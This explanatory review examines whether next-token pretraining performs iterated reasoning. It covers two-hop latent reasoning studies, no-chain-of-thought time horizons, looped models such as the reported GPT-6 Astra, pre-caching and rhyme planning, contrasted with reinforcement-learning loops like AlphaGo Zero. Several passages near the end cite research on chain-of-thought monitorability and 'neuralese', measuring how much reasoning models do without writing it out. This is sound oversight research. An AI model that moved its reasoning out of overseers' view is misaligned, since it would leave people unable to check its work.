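# Whether next-token pretraining implicitly performs iterated reasoning, and what reinforcement learning loops add

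## In what senses could next-token training be an iterated process?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train these models in stages. The largest stage, pretraining, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts recorded text well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

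Reinforcement learning is a loop because the model's output in one round determines what it learns from in the next. Pretraining is a long pass over fixed text, but it could still be iterative in three senses, each of which needs separate evidence. The model might build on its own earlier results while it processes a single sentence, it might do so over months of training, or it might only imitate people who built on theirs.

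### The objective and the machine

Write a text as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the weights as $\theta$ and the corpus as $D$. Pretraining minimises the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the same objective with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise.

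By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that every distribution over texts, including one of careful proofs, can therefore be represented by some next-token predictor. However, training may not find that predictor.

During pretraining the model always receives the true preceding tokens, even where its own guess would have differed. This is called teacher forcing. In use there is no true text to supply, so the software samples a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the two should be treated separately, because errors accumulate only in use. A model that errs on one token in a hundred will go wrong somewhere in a 200-token answer more than 85% of the time. In pretraining, a wrong guess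 is not carried into the next prediction, which starts from the true text again.

Each run of the model, called a forward pass, sends the input through a stack of layers. Each token position has a list of numbers, called activations, that every layer revises. Layers do this partly through attention, an operation that brings in information from earlier positions. The top layer's activations at the last position determine the probabilities for the next token. Information can move to a later position only by also moving up a layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps in a forward pass has about as many steps as there are layers, however long the text is.

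Generation avoids this limit because each new token goes back in at the first layer. Chain of thought uses this by having the model write out intermediate steps and read them back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to prompts whose worked examples included the steps as well as the answers. Researchers then found that adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" also improved performance on many problems.

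Pretraining produces a base model. Many developers then add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as the typical amount. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same loss to a small set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning comes last. Its scores come from human preferences or, in the mathematics and code training that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, from checks of correctness. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that training optimises the model over its own outputs only at this last stage.

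### Looking for an intermediate result

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?" The answer takes three steps: C is 3, so B is 5, so A is 6. Neither 3 nor 5 appears in the question. If the model solves the problem in steps, both values should exist somewhere, and researchers have three main tools for finding them.

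A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given value, such as that of B, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) explains that attention may accumulate information at a position without any later computation retrieving it from there.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information carried by particular activations. The experimenter copies those activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the result applies only to the difference between the two prompts, and only to prompts of the kind tested.

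An ablation deletes or alters some part of the model, and a fall in performance suggests that the part mattered. This inference is uncertain because other parts may compensate for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer increases the effect of another, though *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes such repair to a coupling already present in the intact model. An ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. When Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction in activation space that a probe relied on, a new probe on the same layer fully recovered the information. Deleting all the directions that a linear probe could use reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size.

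Kudo and colleagues used the first two tools on the problem above. Before the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, their best probes decoded C correctly in 51% of cases, B in 23% and A in 18%. While it wrote out its steps, all three figures reached 100%. Their patching results, from a two-step version of the problem, were consistent with this. Changing activations over the written steps changed the final answer, while changing those over the question had little effect.

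So the model did its arithmetic in the text it wrote. But the prompt contained worked examples with written steps, and a model that can write out its steps doesn't need to calculate ahead. Some models can still solve problems when they have to answer without writing steps. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on such arithmetic this way, and it was right more than half the time even on five-step problems. Any intermediate results it produced were in its activations.

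### Four places where results could build on results

The iteration could happen across layers within a single forward pass. For example, the activations at the final question mark might hold 3 at a low layer, 5 at a higher layer and 6 near the top. If so, probes should find the values in that order, and patching in activations that represent C=4 should change the answer to 7. If 5 doesn't appear at any layer, or if the answer stays at 6 after the patch, the model reached the answer some other way, perhaps through a memorised pattern.

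An iterated process need not take its steps in the order a person would. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that track objects through a series of rearrangements, and predicted beforehand what each possible method would look like. If a model handles one rearrangement per layer, the share of sequences a probe can read should grow linearly with depth. If it merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the number it has combined should double at every layer. They found the doubling, sometimes combined with a shortcut, but no sign of step-by-step simulation. Merging counts as iteration because each layer builds on results from the one below, but it takes far fewer steps than handling rearrangements one at a time. Eight rearrangements need only about three rounds. However, the researchers trained or fine-tuned their models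 on this task, so the finding shows that transformers can learn the method, but ordinary text may not teach it.

**Iteration across positions.** The value 3 might instead be stored in the activations at "C=1+2", where later tokens can read it without redoing the sum. Attention only looks backwards, so if "B=2+C" comes first, the value of C isn't yet available when the model processes that equation. With the equations reversed, the model could compute each sum as it reaches it. The claim holds if patching the computed value at the earlier position changes what happens later, and fails if later positions read only the raw digits from "C=1+2" and redo the addition. Each read also moves up a layer, so the number of layers limits this kind of iteration just as it limits iteration through the layers.

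**Iteration across weight updates.** Skills persist from one weight update to the next, but the particular values 3 and 5 are not stored. A model might learn single-digit addition, then how to look up a variable, then how to chain the two. All such training is iterated in a weak sense, since each update begins from the weights that the last one left. The interesting claim is that the later skills depend on the earlier ones. The order in which skills appear cannot establish this, because easy skills tend to come first anyway. A better test is to remove addition from the training text and see whether chaining appears late or not at all. If chaining still appears on schedule, it did not depend on addition.

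Next-token training could be iterated through its corpus, because people have already done a lot of step-by-step reasoning and some of them wrote it down. A web page that reads "C is 3, so B is 5" gives the model an intermediate result, so the model only has to predict the next one. *Why think step by step?* (2023) proposes a broader account, in which written steps help because text tends to mention closely related things together. For example, many pages link France with Paris, and many link Paris with an oceanic climate, so a model can answer a question about the climate of France's capital more easily if it names Paris first. If this is right, written steps should not help a model whose training text lacks such overlapping links.

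### What closing the loop means

None of the four senses involves the model generating its own training data. Pretraining is an open loop because a poor prediction changes the model's weights but not the text it trains on next.

The simplest closed loop is the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It started from random weights and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program learned by playing against itself. At every move, a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, selected a stronger move than the network would have alone. The rules determined the winner, and training then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the result of the game. The adjusted network guided the search in the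 next games, so better play produced better training data, which improved play further (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

The same paper makes a comparison directly relevant to pretraining. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, identical in design, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within 24 hours of starting to train.

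AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by predicting, so prediction itself does not explain this. The difference is that its targets come from its own searches and improve as the network does. Go makes this unusually easy because the rules score every game perfectly and search supplies better moves on demand. In a larger run, the network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale of playing strength. Reinforcement learning on language models usually has no such search. For the arithmetic problem, the model would write several attempts, a checker would compare each final answer with 6, and the update would favour everything in the successful attempts, including the lines "C=3" and "B=5". The model would then be learning from intermediate results that no person wrote. An attempt with a faulty step would earn the same reward if it happened to end in 6.

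### How far can prediction go?

The pseudonymous writer janus, who describes language models as simulators, made the boldest case for pretraining. Janus argues that to predict every kind of text, a network has to capture whatever produced the text. On this view, a perfect predictor would surpass every demonstrator it predicts, because its ability would be limited only by the structure of the world that all their writing jointly implies. Janus cites the Decision Transformer, a sequence predictor that reached leading results on reinforcement learning tasks after training on random behaviour. The example is weak evidence about pretraining on web pages, because the Decision Transformer's training data included rewards, which web pages lack.

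Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a neater example. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever compiled it needed only to multiply, while a model predicting it from left to right has to factorise. The loss thus rewards abilities that the writer never needed. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT model will manage this for large primes, so the example doesn't show how much of what the loss rewards can be learned in training.

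Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objects that better prediction only brings a model closer to the distribution of the text, and that internet text contains no superhuman behaviour. Suppose a model had worked out how to make advanced AI safe. It should still continue the prompt "The solution to alignment is:" as people on the internet would, and they have no solution. A clever prompt can steer the model towards rarer kinds of text, but only kinds that exist. Millidge adds that passively collected data often fit many explanations equally well, which is why scientists run experiments.

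Much of this is compatible with janus's claim, which concerns what a model has had to learn, whereas the point about alignment concerns what it will output. Millidge also allows that pretrained models may hold discoveries that no one has elicited. The main disagreement is over whether text contains enough information about its causes for a predictor to recover them.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but cannot supply knowledge that humans lack. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each stage by testing ideas against the world. Without such testing, they argue, a model becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. Their leading example of learning from experience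 is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

AlphaProof is good evidence that the loop works, but not that it can work without human data, because AlphaProof started from human data. Millidge also thinks the loop can improve only abilities that someone or something can judge. A proof checker judges perfectly, but few other critics are nearly as reliable. Silver has since started a company based on the stronger position that the loop can work without human data. Huang and Lin's announcement of their investment in it, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a planned system that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining.

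## How many reasoning steps can a model take before it writes a word?

Iteration across layers is easiest to see in a question with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person thinks first of Texas and then of Austin. A language model has to give Austin as its next token. If it works out Texas first, it must do so in its activations during a single forward pass, early enough for later layers to use the result.

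A model that correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may not have identified Texas first. Dallas and Austin appear together in a lot of text, so the model could have learned to go straight from one to the other. To test for the intermediate step, some researchers look inside the model for the intermediate answer and then change it. Others write questions that can't be answered from a memorised link.

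### Looking for Texas

In 2024 Yang and colleagues examined the two steps separately in Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. One of their prompts asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", which makes Stevie Wonder the intermediate answer. They measured whether the model's activations pointed to that name more strongly than when the prompt described someone else. Then they pushed the activations further towards the name and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder directly, as it should if the model was using the name. They found substantial evidence for the first step, especially in larger models, but only moderate evidence for the second, with no clear difference by model size.

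Biran and colleagues offered an explanation in the same year. They found that models often identified the intermediate answer in the early layers but began the second step only in later ones. By then, the remaining layers might no longer contain the fact the model needed. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, which gave the second step more layers. In some models, this could correct more than half of the wrong answers. That figure is generous, because it counts an answer as corrected if any one of many copies worked.

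*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why the order of layers could matter so much. Earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers, and a forward pass goes through the layers only once. If "Dallas is in Texas" is stored around layer 10 and "the capital of Texas is Austin" around layer 20, the model can look up one after the other. If the positions are reversed, the model identifies Texas only after it has passed the layers where it could have looked up the capital.

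If facts were spread evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order half the time, three one time in six, and four one time in 24. These figures are pessimistic, since a model may store copies of a fact at several depths.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many unrelated things. The researchers trained a substitute network to reproduce the output of part of each layer using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They call the resulting map of the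 computation an attribution graph.

In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to activate features that make the word "Austin" more likely. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the substitute network, which might work differently from Claude, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so Claude was using the intermediate result, Texas, on this prompt.

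Balesni and colleagues also read the study as evidence of true two-step circuits that exist alongside shortcuts. The same study found features for a rhyme word before the line that ends with it. But the study covers a small number of prompts, and the Anthropic team found its graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of those they tried. The method also takes as given which words the attention operation looks at. Dallas is a well-known city, and a model that can take two steps there may not be able to do so with facts it has rarely seen.

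### Facts that no document connects

Balesni and colleagues invented facts so that a model could answer their questions only by taking both steps. In their first experiment, each set of facts linked a fictional person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. They kept the two facts of each set in separate documents. They also phrased every question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact and not just one wording.

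For 450 of the 693 sets, the training data also included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written steps. This gave the models thousands of examples of combining facts. The other 243 sets provided the test.

The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on new questions that combined them when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. Llama and Qwen, whose probabilities could be checked, gave the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the test answers, so the models had not even made partial progress.

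Two attempts to repair this failed. The first addressed the order of layers by training the first facts into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the second facts into the next 12. Accuracy without written steps did not improve, which suggests that layer order was not the only obstacle. The second attempt rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name at layer 10 whenever it read a combined question. The model learned to do this for the questions in its training data but not for new ones.

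The researchers suspect a mismatch between two ways of representing the same name. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to represent Hay as a word it is about to produce. Learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to start from Hay as a word it has just read. If these representations differ, the model can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model can then read it like any other word.

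The models did better when the two facts appeared together. Llama answered some combined questions without written steps after the researchers put both facts of a set in the same training document. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed with ten irrelevant sets. The first result may not involve two steps because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach a direct link between them. In the second case the model still had to combine the facts, but it could read them from the prompt instead of recalling them.

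The clearest positive result came from an experiment that combined invented facts with real ones. Llama learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. Pretraining text could not have linked the person to Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the combined question without written steps in about 20% of cases. If it had always combined the facts when it knew both, it would have scored roughly 64%, so it succeeded in about a third of the cases where it probably knew both.

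This shows that a model can take two steps it has never seen together, at least when the second fact comes from pretraining. It is unclear why pretraining makes the difference. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising, and they ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the rephrasing of facts as explanations. Scala appears in a huge variety of contexts in pretraining data, which might make facts about it easier to reach from an internal representation, but they did not test this.

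### Do extra layers mean extra steps?

If the number of layers limits how many reasoning steps a model can take in one forward pass, a deeper model should be able to take more. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in 2025 in the open models Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the computation in later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of a model had a large effect, which means that later layers were building on its result. The effect was much smaller in the second half, where layers mostly adjusted the probabilities for the next token.

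The researchers also checked whether models used deeper layers for questions with more steps, and found no evidence that they did. They then compared a shallow model with a deep one by finding the layers whose activations were easiest to translate into each other. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

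This is compatible with the Dallas result, since two steps can fit into the first half of a model, but it counts against the idea that each additional layer adds a step. Training on ordinary text may do little to teach a model long internal chains, because most next tokens do not require them.

### How far recent models get

Tests that look only at a model's answers can cover far more questions than circuit studies. To be informative, they must combine familiar facts in a new way. One way is to link unrelated facts through a number, for example by asking which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model must answer immediately, without writing out any intermediate steps.

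On a set of questions like this, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of those with two steps and 3.9% of those with three. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. With four steps, every model tested was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Any response that returned such reasoning was counted as wrong, but the model may have written some reasoning that wasn't returned.

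The difficulty seems to come more from recalling the facts than from the number of steps. When the prompt included tables of all the possible facts for each step and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of those with four steps. Each step then required only finding a matching entry. This agrees with what Balesni and colleagues saw when they put invented facts in the prompt.

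Adding meaningless text after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and perhaps more chances to find a fact, but they don't add layers to the model.

Trivia questions test only a narrow range of reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a broader measure (CoT is short for chain of thought). Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and elsewhere ran 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and software tool use. They used prompts and restrictions on output format to stop the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

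For each question, the researchers needed the time that a person with a calculator, pen and paper would take. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, and for the rest they used estimates by the model Claude Opus 4.7. They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

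Here $a$ and $b$ are the values that best fit the model's results. The model's time horizon is the value of $t$ at which its chance of success is 50%, which is $t = e^{a/b}$. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes.

Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues obtained this interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs, while also varying the human times to reflect their uncertainty.

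They also checked the trend with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how long humans take: the fewest reasoning tokens an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve the question. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning, and the doubling time was 437 days.

Three minutes of human work does not correspond to any particular number of reasoning steps. A person may spend the time recalling a formula or copying figures, which a model can do immediately or in parallel. Some benchmarks also include factual recall, so the horizon partly reflects knowledge. But a model that normally writes out its reasoning may do unusually badly when forced to answer without doing so, so Ward and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound.

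### Running the same layers again

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, new in September 2026, appears to be far above this trend. Early indications are that its horizon without written reasoning is around 30 minutes, whereas the trend would have reached only about 25 minutes by 2030. One possible explanation was that Astra had seen the benchmark questions in training, so newly written questions were a better test.

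A set of 24 such questions compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, over 540 runs each. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. The most instructive group asks for the inventor a city's airport is named after, then the number of letters in the inventor's surname, then the element with that atomic number. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade, and each harder version adds another lookup at the start.

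| What the question gives the model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, as expected if the model is working through the steps. The drop from 70% to 62% could be chance, since each figure comes from 50 runs, and the last row comes from only 20. The four questions also share an ending, so a shortcut in that part would help with all of them. Still, the results make it hard to attribute Astra's improvement to leaked benchmark questions alone. They also show that the time a person needs for a question corresponds only loosely to the number of steps in it. Astra often got questions wrong that a person who knew the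 facts could answer in under two minutes.

One likely cause is a change in how a model uses its layers. A standard transformer runs easy and hard questions through the same number of layers. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that, without written steps, transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. Writing out steps provably lets transformers solve a wider range of problems.

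It is unclear how much these proofs matter in practice for a model with more than a hundred layers. Some long computations also need few layers, like the rearrangements that models merged in pairs. A chain of lookups is harder to shorten this way. To combine "the state containing" with "the capital of" before identifying the state, a model would need to represent the capitals of all 50 states at once.

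A looped model removes the fixed limit by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, feeding the block's activations back into it each time. This makes the depth equal to the number of layers multiplied by the number of loops, without adding weights. Unlike chain of thought, looping does not require the model to reduce each intermediate result to a single word.

Geiping and colleagues built a model of this kind in 2025 with 3.5 billion weights. They varied the number of loops at random during pretraining so that users could choose it later, and accuracy on reasoning benchmarks rose with more loops, up to a point. Ouro, a family of looped models from the same year, was pretrained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Its two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, matched standard models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. The Ouro team found that the advantage came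 from better use of the facts a model had stored, and that looping did not let it store more.

We would expect this from the argument about the order of layers. If each fact sits at one random depth, a single pass can follow a chain of four facts only when they lie in the right order, which is one arrangement in 24. A second pass can use facts that the first pass reached too late, so 12 of the 24 arrangements work. On this simplified picture, doubling the depth makes a four-step chain 12 times as likely to succeed. Correct order was not enough for Balesni and colleagues' invented facts, but looping may also help with the mismatch they suspected. Since the block receives its own output as input, training should push it to represent results in a form it can reuse.

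More loops do not always help. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a failure called latent overthinking, in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and sometimes undo finished solutions. It also presents a remedy, a learned connection that controls how much of the earlier state to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a model with only 7 million weights solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. Sudoku suits this method because the puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it. A model that has to recall facts may gain less from so many steps.

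*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says that an anonymous source told the news outlet The Information that Astra is looped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's and did not deny that the model uses recurrence. A modest increase in depth could still matter a great deal if it comes from a second pass over the same facts. But Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, including how well it predicts text, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of looping.

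### Which stage of training supplies the ability?

All the models in these tests had some training after pretraining, so we can't tell from their scores alone where the ability comes from. One way to find out is to compare each model's score with how well its base model predicts text. This is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

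OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer draganover, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity become better at unwritten reasoning after fine-tuning. This correlation could have other explanations, because newer models tend to have both better pretraining and more training afterwards.

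The history of OpenAI's models offers a way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's published figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and improved markedly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The models still made great progress during the flat period, and Mowshowitz attributes this almost entirely to later training and the move to written reasoning. If unwritten reasoning depends mainly on pretraining, it should have improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

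Ward and colleagues' trend for 2019 to 2026 is too coarse to confirm this, but part of their analysis is consistent with it. They compare their doubling time of 373 days with one of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 also did worse than the older Opus 4 on the multi-step trivia questions, so general progress does not automatically improve reasoning before writing. The perplexity figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and measured perplexity on a small amount of text.

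There is also reason to expect reinforcement learning to do little to increase the number of steps a model can take before it writes. When a model can write at any length before answering, it gets the same reward whether it works out a step in its activations or in writing, and writing is usually more reliable. A reward that penalised long answers would change this, because the model would score higher if it didn't write out steps it could do internally. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, without letting it write out steps in either test.

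## Does a model compute now what it will need several words later?

Given the prompt "C=1+2, B=2+C, A=1+B", a model could work out C at the first comma and store it for use at later positions. It isn't obvious why pretraining would teach this, because at the comma the model only has to predict the next token, and knowing that C is 3 doesn't help with that.

### How a later error trains an earlier position

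Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Suppose the model gives a low probability to the correct value of A. The loss on that prediction depends on the activations at that position and, through attention, on those at "C=1+2". Backpropagation follows the same path in reverse, so the weight update makes the earlier activations more useful for predicting A.

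The model uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. To separate their effects, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. For one text, the gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The first sum trains each position for its own next token, and the second trains it for predictions made later.

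Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used this split to distinguish two reasons why earlier activations might help later predictions. One, pre-caching, is that the model computes something useless for the next token because it will help later. Only this explanation needs the second sum. The other, breadcrumbs, is that the information that best predicts the next token also happens to help later. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps predict the next word and most of the words after it.

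### Cutting the backward flow

Wu and colleagues therefore trained models with the second sum removed, a method they call myopic training. Later positions could still read earlier activations, but their errors no longer affected how the model learned to compute those activations. The resulting rise in loss shows how much pre-caching contributes.

The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number $x$ and a switch. It should return $x$ when the switch is off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer model does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored sines when the switch is on.

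With ordinary training, the model learned to do this, and a probe could read each sine after the first layer. When the switch was on 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Ordinary training still had a large advantage when the switch was on only 1% of the time, even though about 90% of the sines then went unused.

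On ordinary text the effect was much smaller. A 124-million-weight model with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training thus kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, so breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit.

The gap grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so part of their gap may come from disrupting what they had learned. All the training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which limits how much preparation could help.

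Pre-caching may also explain why meaningless tokens after a question helped Gemini 3 Pro. Wu and colleagues found evidence that models doing a multiplication task rely on pre-caching to use such tokens.

### Information with no immediate use

There is another reason why a model might compute something that doesn't help with the next token. Since the same weights run at every position, a calculation that the model learns where it is useful will also take place where it isn't. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. For the activations at a chosen layer and position, they split the gradient into three parts:

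$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part passes through these activations to the loss on the next token, and the pre-cached part passes through them to later losses. The shared part doesn't pass through them, but still affects them because it changes the common weights. The researchers repeated a training run with the same data in the same order, which let them measure how far each part had pushed the model towards representing a given piece of information.

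They applied this to a model trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which the position determines the legal moves. Probes could read the contents of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than those of squares that do. For the irrelevant squares, the direct part had no effect distinguishable from zero, while the other two parts pushed the model towards representing them. So when a probe finds information that has no immediate use, the model may have learned it through circuit sharing, without any training pressure to prepare for later moves.

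But preparation was essential in another of their tasks, finding the token that most often followed "A". One layer has to mark the positions just after an "A", and the next has to collect the tokens at those positions. Myopic models couldn't learn this, because the mark only helps at later positions. Iteration across positions requires later computation to build on earlier results in this way.

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a far larger gap than Wu and colleagues found with a bigger model. The value of pre-caching therefore depends on the text and the model's design as well as its size. Probes recovered parts of speech and other grammatical information about as well from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, so missing grammatical information can't explain the gap.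 But pre-caching helped the ordinary models represent how far into a story a passage came.

In their last experiment, Rofin and colleagues looked for a link between pre-caching and how well future tokens can be read from a model's activations. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, they estimated how strongly each feature affected later predictions compared with the next one. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features with relatively more effect on later predictions contributed less to this map. They take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

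It is a good reason not to treat readable future tokens as proof of planning. It is weaker evidence that pre-caching is rare, because a stored intermediate result doesn't have to resemble any future token. For example, the sines in Wu and colleagues' task never appear in the output.

### Writing towards a rhyme

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model's representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that suit it (backward planning). A poet plans backward in this sense when writing a line to lead up to a rhyme already chosen.

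The best-known case comes from the Anthropic team that traced the Dallas question. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

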